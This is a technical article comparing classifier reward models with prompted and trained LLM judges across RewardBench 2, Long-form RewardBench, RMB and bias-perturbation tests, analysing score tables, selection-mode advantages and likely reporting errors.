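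One pair of rows suggests that judge scores are not a reliable measure of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro is larger and more expensive than the first-place model, which is from the same family, but it scored only 67.7 and came 21st. Both were preview versions that Google offered before the final release.

### Results since then

The leaderboard has changed since June 2025, partly for reasons unrelated to new results. The file history of *reward-bench*, Ai2's Hugging Face page for the leaderboard, includes a change from around August 2025 described as "hide preview models from leaderboard". If this covers the Gemini previews, it removed the June leader and put a classifier in first place.

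The RewardBench 2 paper by Malik and colleagues appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The conference's page calls it *RewardEval*, while the proceedings record keeps the name RewardBench 2. The results table also seems to be new. A summary of the conference version on the website Paper Notes shows five rows of the table. These are too few to count models by type, but the top scores are clearly higher than in June 2025. *Skill-RM* (2026), a paper on judges that draw on written criteria and other resources, gives further scores for selected models.

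| Model | Type | Parameters | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 8 billion | 84.1 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Judge with written rubrics | 32 billion | 82.3 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Trained judge | 72 billion | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | Not published | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 8 billion | 78.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 70 billion | 76.5 |
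| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trained judge | 32 billion | 71.0 |
| RRM-32B | Trained judge | 32 billion | 70.1 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, five votes per item | Trained judge | 8 billion | 67.3 |

The scores for LMUnit and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the Paper Notes summary, and the others appear in *Skill-RM*. Both sources give 84.1 for the Skywork classifier. Researchers often run some of the models themselves, so the judges' scores may come from different prompts and settings.

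Neither type has a clear lead in this table. A classifier has the highest score, but judges take the next three places and the last three. Scores vary far more within each type than between the best classifier and the best judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 11.8 points higher than it did in June 2025. The June entry was a preview and the new one may be the final release, so a change in the model, the prompt or both could explain the rise.

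Stanford AIMS Lab's RewardBench 2 page listed 188 systems in August 2026 but doesn't break them down by type. Malik and colleagues ran the benchmark on 160 models, including about 125 classifiers they had trained themselves. If the 188 systems include those classifiers, many entries could be closely related, and a count by type would mostly reflect one team's experiments.

The mix also depends on which models researchers choose to test. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to different preferences, evaluates 24 configurations drawn from seven series of classifiers, five general-purpose models used as judges and two DPO models. All five judges have open weights, and they range from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct up to DeepSeek-V3.2.

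Older classifiers tend to stay in use. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, names nine of the classifiers it evaluates. Six of them were already in the top 20 of the 2024 RewardBench paper. Comparing these with new judges would mix the effect of model type with the effect of two years of general progress.

### Why the mix looks this way

Some of the pattern comes from how models get onto a leaderboard. According to the *reward bench* instructions, developers request a listing by opening a GitHub issue with the model's Hugging Face name. This works best for models with public weights in a standard format. Most classifiers fit that description because they load through the same software class and output a number. The original leaderboard also listed scores that developers had measured themselves, marked with an asterisk as unverified.

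A prompted judge doesn't fit this process as well. It is someone else's model plus a set of instructions, so often nobody has a new model to submit. Ai2 invites developers to contribute custom prompts for their judges, but a prompt takes little work to write and brings its author little credit. The commercial judges in the June 2025 table are there because Ai2 decided to test them.

The two types also have nearly opposite compute needs. A classifier takes a lot of compute to train but little to test. One pass through the training data took 64 GPU hours for each of the team's classifiers with 8 billion parameters and 1,280 GPU hours for each one with 70 billion. Running the benchmark on all 160 models took about 30 GPU hours in total. A team that has already trained a classifier therefore has good reason to spend a few more minutes getting a public score.

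The expense of a prompted judge comes from running the test. In rating mode, the judge has to rate 7,052 answers outside the Ties domain. If it writes 300 tokens for each, it generates about 2.1 million tokens, and if it reasons for 2,000 tokens first, the total rises to about 16 million. A classifier reads the same answers without generating text. Providers of commercial judges charge for every token, so testing each additional prompt or mode adds to the expense.

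Access also affects which model types appear on leaderboards. Anyone can pay to use Gemini or Claude as a judge, but the classifiers that Google and Anthropic use to train their own models are not public. Leaderboards therefore compare the best commercial judges with the best open classifiers. A private classifier with several hundred billion parameters could outperform every listed model without appearing on any public leaderboard.

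### Why rank is a poor guide to type

In the June 2025 table, the judges average 71.4 and the classifiers 72.2. These averages are close partly because the table includes only top-scoring models, so they don't show that judges and classifiers are about equally good. The models also differ in ways that affect the score more than their type does.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that classifiers did better than generative models at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers gained little even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. A table of small models would therefore favour classifiers, but judges might do better in a table of large ones. Ten of the 17 classifiers in the June 2025 table have 8 billion parameters. The sizes of the commercial judges are not public, but most are probably much larger.

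Experiments by Malik and colleagues quantify some of the other differences. They trained classifiers on several base models with the same combined preference data and reported the best result for each. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scores ranged from 64.9 for a base version of Llama to 73.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 Instruct from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only 3.3 points, from 72.8 to 76.1.

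Training settings mattered even more. With the same base model and data, two combinations of learning rate and number of passes through the data produced classifiers that scored 49.8 and 63.5. That 13.7-point gap is larger than the 12.3 points between first and last place in the June 2025 table. An unusually good or bad classifier may therefore reflect its developers' choices more than the quality of classifiers in general.

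The Skywork models show how much training data can matter. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.1 in June 2025, and its successor, built on the same base model, scores 84.1. The first version's preference data consists of about 80,000 pairs, while *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the paper behind the second version, describes training on 26 million. People verified some of the labels, and language models curated the rest using those labels as a guide. The paper reports that these classifiers beat the latest generative reward models, but this doesn't show that a classifier is the better design, because a judge trained on the same data might have improved as much.

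*RRC* (2026) reports the opposite order, with generative reward models significantly outperforming classifiers at ranking answers. But it found the generative models less well suited to supplying numerical rewards in reinforcement learning, so the better type may also depend on the task.

Tuning to the benchmark is harder to measure. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less closely for other developers' models than for their own. They suggest that outside developers may have optimized for the first version, either deliberately or by choosing training data that happened to raise the score. They also describe the original Skywork data as a selection from existing datasets that yields very high scores on existing benchmarks.

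Skywork's second version raised similar doubts. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, zhilin123 measured it at 82% on JudgeBench, where the best earlier Bradley-Terry model had reached 74%. The classifier has 8 billion parameters, yet it scored higher than OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high, which reached 80.9%. The post treats the result as a breakthrough if it is genuine, but its title suggests little faith in benchmarks with publicly available data. A jump of this size could come from much better training data, training on material similar to the test, or both, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

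Commercial judges could benefit from contamination too, because their training data is secret and the RewardBench 2 items have been public since June 2025. They might also seem to have an advantage in Factuality, where judges helped produce the labels. GPT-4o labelled the four answers to each item, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the one it judged most accurate. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed, so Claude had picked the chosen answer on every remaining item.

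Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3 on Factuality in the benchmark table, and GPT-4o scored 56.8. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark used different instructions from the labelling step, or a different mode. A model that can identify the most accurate answer when asked for accuracy may choose another when asked for the best answer overall. A ranking by model type also does not account for these differences in how judges are prompted.

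### The advantage of reporting the better of two modes

Each judge's published score is the higher of its scores in selection and rating modes, while a classifier has only one score. Because each score includes some luck, taking the higher of two raises the expected score even if the two modes are equally good.

Suppose a judge and a classifier are equally good, with a long-run score of 72, and that luck moves any single result up or down by 2 points with equal probability. The classifier scores 70 half the time and 74 half the time, for an average of 72. The judge has two results, which gives four equally likely outcomes if the luck in one is independent of the luck in the other:

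| Selection mode | Rating mode | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 70 | 74 | 74 |
| 74 | 70 | 74 |
| 74 | 74 | 74 |

The judge is no better than the classifier, but it had two attempts, so its average reported score is 73, one point higher than the classifier's. It scores higher than the classifier 37.5% of the time and lower 12.5% of the time, and they tie in the remaining cases.

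Real scores vary continuously, but the effect has a simple formula if they follow a normal distribution. Let μ be the long-run score in both modes, σ the standard deviation of the luck in each, and ρ the correlation between the two. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them, and the expected distance between the two scores is 2σ√((1 − ρ)/π). So

$$E[\max(S_1, S_2)] = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

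With σ = 1.1, the standard error calculated above for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the boost is about 0.6 points if the errors in the two modes are independent. It should be smaller in practice because both modes use the same prompts, so a favourable sample would tend to help both, and because the Ties score comes from rating mode either way. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the boost to about 0.4 points. These amounts are small, but they are close to Gemini's lead of 0.5 points. Subtracting 0.6 from every judge in the June 2025 table would put QRM-Gemma-2-27B first, although three judges would remain in the top ten.

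Some of the gain from trying two modes is legitimate. If a judge really is 5 points better in rating mode, its users can run it that way. Only the part of the gain that comes from luck is a problem. One remedy would be to choose the mode using half of the prompts and report the score on the other half. Publishing the scores for both modes would be simpler and would show how much the choice matters for each judge.

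Classifiers can benefit from the same effect at an earlier stage. For its main comparison of base models and training data, the team reported the best of its classifiers across training settings and random seeds. In one case, two classifiers with the same listed settings scored 72.9 and 71.9, presumably because of the seed. Other developers may train several versions and submit the highest scorer. If ten versions are equally good and their luck is independent, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their long-run average, compared with about 0.56 for the better of two. A classifier's single published score may therefore include more luck than a judge's, depending on how many versions its developers tested before submitting one.

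## Comparisons of both types on the same items

Judges and classifiers have almost the same average score in the June 2025 RewardBench 2 table, but their strengths differ by domain. The best judges score higher than the best classifiers in Math and precise instruction following, and lower in Safety and Focus. Scores also vary widely within each type, so a model's type is a weak predictor of its score, even within one domain.

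### Domain scores on RewardBench 2

The ranges and averages below are calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues published for 17 classifiers and eight judges.

| Domain | Classifiers, range | Classifiers, average | Judges, range | Judges, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 62.7–81.3 | 73.1 | 56.8–82.9 | 70.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 35.0–45.0 | 39.9 | 33.1–55.3 | 43.6 |
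| Math | 57.9–70.5 | 64.5 | 53.4–81.1 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 82.2–96.9 | 91.2 | 72.6–90.9 | 86.8 |
| Focus | 76.6–97.6 | 89.4 | 72.9–92.1 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 60.6–88.3 | 75.0 | 67.2–85.4 | 77.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest Math score, 81.1, and three other judges also beat the best classifier's 70.5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4, lower than any classifier. In precise instruction following, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 55, ten points above the best classifier, while GPT-4o had the lowest score of all 25 models. Written reasoning should help a judge most in these two domains, but both have few items, and the top judges' leads come to only about 19 items in Math and 16 in instruction following.

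In Safety, ten of the 17 classifiers beat the best judge, and all ten come from developers other than Ai2. The six classifiers that Ai2 trained average about 88, only a point above the judges, while the other 11 average 93. The classifiers' lead in Safety may therefore come mostly from tuning to the original RewardBench, which also had a safety section. That explanation is less likely in Focus, where Ai2's classifiers average 85.7, still five points above the judges.

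### Long answers

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, compared the two types on much longer texts. The chosen answers average 3,208 tokens and the rejected ones 2,741, while most earlier benchmarks use answers of tens to hundreds of tokens. The stated total is 1,816 items, but the counts for the five subsets add up to only about 1,580. Four subsets cover question answering (QA), answers based on retrieved documents (RAG), chat and writing. Each of their items has three rejected answers, so random guessing scores 25%. The fifth subset, Reasoning, uses pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, so random guessing scores 50%.

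Language models produced most of the labels. For each prompt outside Reasoning, GPT-4o wrote a list of weighted criteria and scored the answers against them. The team then picked one answer at random as the chosen answer and three lower-scoring answers to pair with it. It kept the item only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the chosen answer in all three pairs. For Reasoning, a program checked the solutions.

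The chosen answers are on average 44% longer in QA and 55% longer in RAG, so a reward model that simply prefers longer answers would probably beat random guessing. Huang and colleagues argue that detail is a real merit in long-form writing. That is reasonable, but a high score could reflect either good judgment or a bias towards length.

The main results cover 16 classifiers and six judges, with the judges in selection mode. These are the first six entries and the last:

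| Model | Type | QA | RAG | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Classifier | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 74.4 |
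| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 59.7 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 | 60.9 |

The classifiers average 70.2 and the judges 70.3, and judges take three of the first six places even though 16 of the 22 entries are classifiers. Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers perform better overall, but a fairer conclusion is that classifiers with 3 to 70 billion parameters can match much more expensive commercial judges on this test.

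The top classifier's rank also depends on a doubtful score. The two Skywork V2 models scored 87.5 and 85.9 on QA, while no other model in the table scored above 61.1. Their published overall scores, 74.9 and 71.5, also differ from the averages of their subset scores weighted by number of items, which are 75.5 and 72.9. The same calculation reproduces most other rows to within 0.1. If the leading model had scored 61.1 on QA, its overall score would be below 72 and GPT-4.1 would be first.

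GPT-4o came last even though its own scores had determined which answers could be chosen. When labeling, it rated one answer at a time against criteria written for that prompt, but in the test it picked the best of four answers using a general instruction. As with the Factuality labels in RewardBench 2, the same model apparently judges differently when the instructions and format change.

### Mathematics and reasoning

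On Reasoning, the six judges average 77.6 and the classifiers 70.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only judge above 90%, and the other five score between 70.3 and 80.1. The best classifier, which has just 3 billion parameters, beats four of the six judges. Huang and colleagues say that judges exceed 90% while classifiers stay at around 70% because they cannot reason in writing. The results support a moderate advantage for judges, but they don't establish that classifiers have a ceiling at 70%.

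*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports further results by subject on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which is designed to penalise reward models that respond to style instead of content. On RM-Bench mathematics, the trained judge JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 and the best of four classifiers scored 71.4. But in RewardBench's Reasoning section, the classifier ArmoRM scored higher than the best judge, 97.3 to 93.7.

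ArmoRM scored 57.5 on RM-Bench's math items and 53.1 on its code items. A classifier that could reliably tell correct solutions from wrong ones should not score 40 points lower on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, since both test that ability. ArmoRM seems more likely to have benefited from familiar data or stylistic cues in RewardBench.

A judge that writes out its reasoning doesn't necessarily score high. Chen and colleagues list six trained judges built on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, with scores on RM-Bench mathematics that range from 69.2 to 86.4. Three of the six score below the best classifier. How a judge learns to reason apparently matters more than whether it writes out its reasoning.

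All four classifiers in this comparison are older models. Chen and colleagues claim that their judge, which averages 81.1 over the two benchmarks, surpasses all open-source reward models. But it scores 86.1 on RewardBench, and the results table in *Long-form RewardBench* lists several open classifiers at 93 to 95 there. The claim therefore holds only for the models they included.

### Selection mode against rating mode

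Huang and colleagues ran all six judges in both modes:

| Judge | Selection mode | Rating mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6 | 40.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 41.1 |

Much of the drop comes from the scoring rule. An item counts as wrong if any rejected answer gets the same rating as the chosen one, whereas RewardBench 2 gives partial credit for ties. Under the stricter rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.8% on RAG and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.3% on QA, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. Ties must account for most of these failures. Without them, such scores would mean that the judges systematically preferred the worse answers, which their results in selection mode make very unlikely.

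GPT-4o's ratings show how much the instructions matter in this mode. It scored 14.2% on QA, even though it had rated the chosen answer above all three rejected ones on every item when given the labelling instructions. The weighted criteria probably helped by producing finer scores and fewer ties.

Claude Opus 4's row contains an error. Its overall score in rating mode is listed as 58.9, but an average can't be lower than all five of its subset scores (66.4, 71.8, 82.5, 80.0 and 66.4). If the subset scores are correct, the overall score should be about 73.4, only a point below its score in selection mode. That would contradict the paper's conclusion that rating mode is consistently much worse.

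RewardBench 2 provides another reason for doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1% on the 183 Math items, but 148 correct items would give 80.9% and 149 would give 81.4%. The model must have received fractional credit, which suggests that Malik and colleagues reported its rating-mode result because it was the better of the two. The same judge lost 33 points in rating mode on long answers. Answer length may contribute to this difference, but the tie rule probably explains a large part of it.

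Classifiers almost never have this problem because they nearly always give different answers different scores. Huang and colleagues say they always do, but RewardBench 2 has an apparent exception. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 40.3% in precise instruction following, which corresponds to 64.5 of 160 items. The half item suggests a tie, perhaps because low numerical precision rounded two close scores to the same value.

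### Trained judges and unreadable verdicts

Trained judges did much worse than prompted ones on long answers, largely because the program could not read their verdicts. Huang and colleagues tested three on the four subsets with several rejected answers:

| Trained judge | Mode | Score | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B | Selection | 51.6 | 23.3% |
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B | Rating | 37.1 | 46.7% |
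| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | Selection | 57.3 | 7.9% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | Rating | 25.6 | 71.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Selection | 25.1 | 68.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Rating | 24.3 | 73.9% |

The team explains that these models had overfitted to comparing two answers. When the task changed, they often failed to produce a verdict in the required format. Skywork-Critic's score of 25.1 is therefore weak evidence about its judgment. If 68.8% of a judge's outputs were invalid and counted as wrong, it could score at most about 31%, however good its judgment. A classifier can't fail in this way, because it outputs a number for any text.

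A benchmark can avoid the problem by asking only for comparisons of two answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this even for items with several rejected answers. The judge compares the best answer with each of the others in a separate prompt and passes the item only if it picks the best answer every time. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B passed 60.0% of such items in RMB's helpfulness part. RMB's prompts and answers are different and much shorter, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with the format having caused most of the model's failures on long answers.

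### Results on RMB

RMB has over 3,000 prompts from real users, in 37 scenarios that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo proposed up to five important criteria for each prompt and used them to rate the answers. The resulting labels matched human choices on about 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs, so even a perfect reward model might disagree with many of the labels.

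Zhou and colleagues concluded that judges show great promise, while *Long-form RewardBench* had a quite different emphasis. GPT-4o came first with an overall score of 73.8%, and the best classifier, Starling-RM-34B, came third with 71.2%. On helpfulness items with several rejected answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 70.5%, compared with 67.9% for the best classifier, Eurus-RM-7b. GPT-4o may have come first partly because another OpenAI model produced the labels.

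The ranking probably places the two trained judges too low. Each has the same harmlessness score for pairs as for items with several rejected answers, 61.4% for the larger Skywork-Critic and 57.8% for the smaller one. But in the results by scenario, they score between 78% and 91% on harmlessness pairs, so the summary table seems to repeat one column by mistake. Correcting the pair scores would move the larger model from tenth place to about fourth, close behind Starling.

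Zhou and colleagues also found that judges lose more accuracy than classifiers when an item has several rejected answers instead of one. On helpfulness, the average drop is 19.1 points for judges and 16.7 for classifiers. The weaker judges account for this difference. Mistral Large, a judge, and Eurus-RM-7b, a classifier, are both correct on about 82% of pairs and about 68% of items with several rejected answers.

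The gap is wider on harmlessness. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the classifier ArmoRM both win about 66% of pairs, but on the larger items, which require several wins, Gemini passes 29.9% and ArmoRM passes 49.7%. The team notes that judges sometimes give neutral responses to harmful material because of their safety training. One neutral response is enough to fail a larger item, which may explain part of Gemini's low score.

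#### Criteria and votes

The standard RMB instructions tell the judge to consider "factors such as helpfulness". Zhou and colleagues tested a version that also lists relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tested the standard instructions with "Let's think step by step" at the end. For helpfulness items with several rejected answers, the table shows the percentage of items each judge passed.

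| Judge | Standard | More criteria | "Step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.8 | 63.9 | 66.6 |
| Mistral Large | 67.8 | 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 64.5 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 48.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 28.9 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

The longer list of criteria lowered the scores of five of the six judges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it made the task harder, or that no single set of criteria fits every prompt. The labels came from criteria written for each prompt, so a general list may also have directed the judges to qualities that didn't affect the label. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to most judges but raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 10.4 points. The standard instructions already asked for a short explanation, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of reasoning.

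The team also tried majority voting, but to deal with unreliable labels rather than to improve the judges. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B each compared every pair ten times, giving 20 votes per pair. The team used the share of votes for the more popular answer as a measure of confidence and gave more weight to pairs with higher confidence. This did not make benchmark scores better predictors of how well reward models perform in best-of-N sampling. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the weighting mainly made the test easier.

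### Training both types on the same data

*HelpSteer3-Preference* trained both types, but from different base models. Training both from the same base model on the same preference data is a better test of the two designs.

*GRAM* reports results for a classifier and a generative model trained on up to 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The classifier was more accurate on 1,000 held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but the generative model was more accurate on about 3,000 items from RewardBench. The gains *GRAM* reports for its improved method imply a 5.9-point gap between the two basic versions on RewardBench, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the base.

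The generative model in *GRAM* outputs only a single label, so written reasoning can't explain this gap. *GRAM* argues that a classifier overfits more easily because its training task is simpler. The generative model has to process an instruction and two answers together, and this extra difficulty may force it to learn more general patterns.

*RRC*, from the same research group, trained both types from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The judge did significantly better at ranking answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Both were trained on the same examples, which included explanations written by people. The judge could use these explanations to learn to reason, while the standard classifier loss uses only the choice between the answers, so part of the judge's advantage may come from the explanations.

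The advantage largely disappeared in reinforcement learning. *RRC* first had the judge compare each new answer with a reference answer and used the probability of the winning label as the reward. This probability is often close to 0 or 1 after the judge has written its reasoning, so a slightly better answer and a much better one can receive almost the same reward. *RRC* then had the judge compare the new answers with each other and rewarded each one by its number of wins. This raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, from 35.8% to 41.3%. The first method had lost much of the useful information in the judge's rankings when it converted them into numbers.

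*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which a judge and a classifier with the same base model chose among 16 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The final answer was correct 93.4% of the time with the judge and about 91.0% with the classifier. This 2.4-point difference means about a quarter fewer wrong answers with the judge.

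The results of the long-form experiment by Huang and colleagues suggest the opposite. They built 30,000 preference pairs using the same kind of automatic labelling as in their benchmark, split them into four groups by length, and trained classifiers and judges on each group. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed with the length of the training answers. The judges did better after training on longer answers, and those based on Qwen clearly outperformed those based on Llama.

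The paper takes this result as evidence that classifiers generalise better than judges trained on the same data. The evidence is good for changes in length, since a classifier trained on short answers still worked on long ones. It doesn't contradict *GRAM*, which tested a change of dataset instead. A developer who has only short training examples but needs to score long reports may do better with a classifier. A judge may be better if the developer expects unfamiliar types of prompt.

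### Equal accuracy with different errors

Two reward models with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different items. Let a and b be their accuracies on pairs, and let o be the share of items that both get wrong. The models fail on shares 1 − a and 1 − b of the items. Adding these counts the shared errors twice, so the share that at least one model gets wrong is (1 − a) + (1 − b) − o. Both are right on the rest:

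$$\text{both right} = a + b - 1 + o$$

On a pair, two models that are both wrong have picked the same rejected answer, so they also agree there. The total agreement is

$$\text{agreement} = a + b - 1 + 2o$$

For two models with 80% accuracy, this is 60% plus twice the shared errors:

| Errors of the two models | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in common | 60% | 0% | 60% |
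| Independent errors | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| Identical errors | 80% | 20% | 100% |

Two models with the same accuracy can be right on different items, especially when that accuracy is low. Many models score about 40% in precise instruction following on RewardBench 2. Two such models could each be right on 64 of the 160 items and have no correct items in common.

Published domain scores put bounds on how much a judge's errors overlap with a classifier's. Gemini 2.5 Flash and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the best judge and the best classifier in the June 2025 table, are half a point apart on average, but 12.8 points apart in Factuality and 18.1 in precise instruction following. Depending on how much their errors overlap within each domain, their results differ on between about 10% (175) and about 37% of the 1,763 items outside Ties. Finding the exact figure would require comparing their results on each item.

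The overlap also affects how much confidence a lead deserves. If d is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right, δ is the difference between their accuracies and n is the number of items, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

In Math, Gemini leads the best classifier by 10.6 points on 183 items. The standard error of that lead is between about 2.3 points, if the two models miss as many of the same items as possible, and 5.1 points, if they miss as few of the same items as possible. The lead is therefore between about two times its standard error and more than four times, which would make it very secure. The published scores aren't enough to narrow this range.

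RMB's voting experiment offers indirect evidence that classifiers and generative judges err on some of the same items. When RMB gave more weight to items on which its two voting judges were consistent, the scores of all eight classifiers in the comparison rose by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Items on which the judges were inconsistent therefore tended to be harder for classifiers too. The two judges gained more, 4.6 and 4.8 points, which suggests that some of the difficulty was specific to them.

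## Tests that alter the input on purpose

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone why a reward model gets an item wrong. To find out, researchers change one feature of the item, such as the tone of an answer or the position of an error, and check whether the verdict changes. If it does and nothing else differs, that feature is the likely cause, though some judges give different verdicts even on identical input.

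### Errors inserted into long answers

Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 100 prompts from Long-form RewardBench, leaving out the mathematics items because an inserted error would break the chain of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 wrote eight answers to each prompt, ranging from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team made the rejected answers by inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase. They inserted a similar but true or harmless passage at the same point in each chosen answer, so a reward model couldn't succeed just by noticing which text contained an interruption.

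Each answer has one insertion point for every 1,000 tokens, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 points per prompt. With 100 prompts and two kinds of error, the total is 7,200, the same as the number of pairs in the test. Each pair therefore seems to contain a single error, and each combination of length, position and error type has about 100 pairs. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for one combination is about 4 percentage points, so only trends across several combinations are informative.

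GPT-4o, the judge in the test, did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the answers grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than near the beginning or end, a pattern known from earlier research on long inputs as "lost in the middle". The accuracy of the classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was steadier as length increased, but it depended strongly on the error's position and was highest near the end.

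Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned this from its training pairs. The two texts in a pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later, so the useful information comes later. The classifier's design might also contribute, because the score comes from the final token's representation. Retraining a classifier on long answers with early errors would help separate the two explanations, because if the weakness disappeared, the design couldn't be the main cause.

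The judge's decline also has two possible causes. If GPT-4o received both answers in one prompt, as in the benchmark's main results, it processed about 16,000 tokens at once for a pair of 8,000-token answers. The classifier processed at most about half that many at once. Running GPT-4o in rating mode on the same pairs would show how much of the decline comes from judging both answers in one prompt.

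The test includes only one model of each type, so it can't show how judges and classifiers differ in general. GPT-4o is also a weak representative, since it ranked last of the 22 models in the benchmark's main results.

### Twelve biases in 18 models

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RMB, tested 11 judges and seven classifiers. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, takes human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset and adds a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict.

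Seven of the 12 biases concern style: length, references to authorities, attractive formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user, emotional tone and concrete detail. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the rejected one and removing it from the chosen one. For example, a rejected answer that falsely claims 0.11 is greater than 0.9 might now cite an invented reference book. Two other biases concern identity. For these, the chosen answer gets an opening statement such as "I am a woman", and the rejected answer stays the same.

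The last three biases apply only to judges that see both answers together. One test swaps the order of the answers. Another adds a claim that most people prefer the rejected answer. The third inserts between the answers the words "wait, wait, wait" and a promise to think again, so the second answer looks like a correction of the first.

The team measured how often each cue spoiled a correct verdict:

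$$\text{sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

If a reward model gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and then gets 16 of those 80 wrong, its sensitivity rate is 20%.

The published overall rates cover all 12 biases for judges but only nine for classifiers, so they aren't directly comparable. For both, the table shows average rates in percent across the nine shared biases, calculated from the published results and weighted by the number of items.

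| Group | Models | Nine biases | Length | Formatting | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prompted judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi K2) | 4 | 10.9 | 19.3 | 16.4 | 12.9 | 17.2 |
| Small prompted judges (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 2 | 22.7 | 38.7 | 32.3 | 21.9 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older prompted judge | 1 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Trained judges (JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus, Selene) | 4 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 49.7 | 22.7 | 28.5 |
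| Skywork V2 classifiers | 2 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 21.3 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
| Older Skywork classifier and GRM | 2 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 48.5 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| Ai2's classifiers | 3 | 25.0 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 33.7 | 45.8 |

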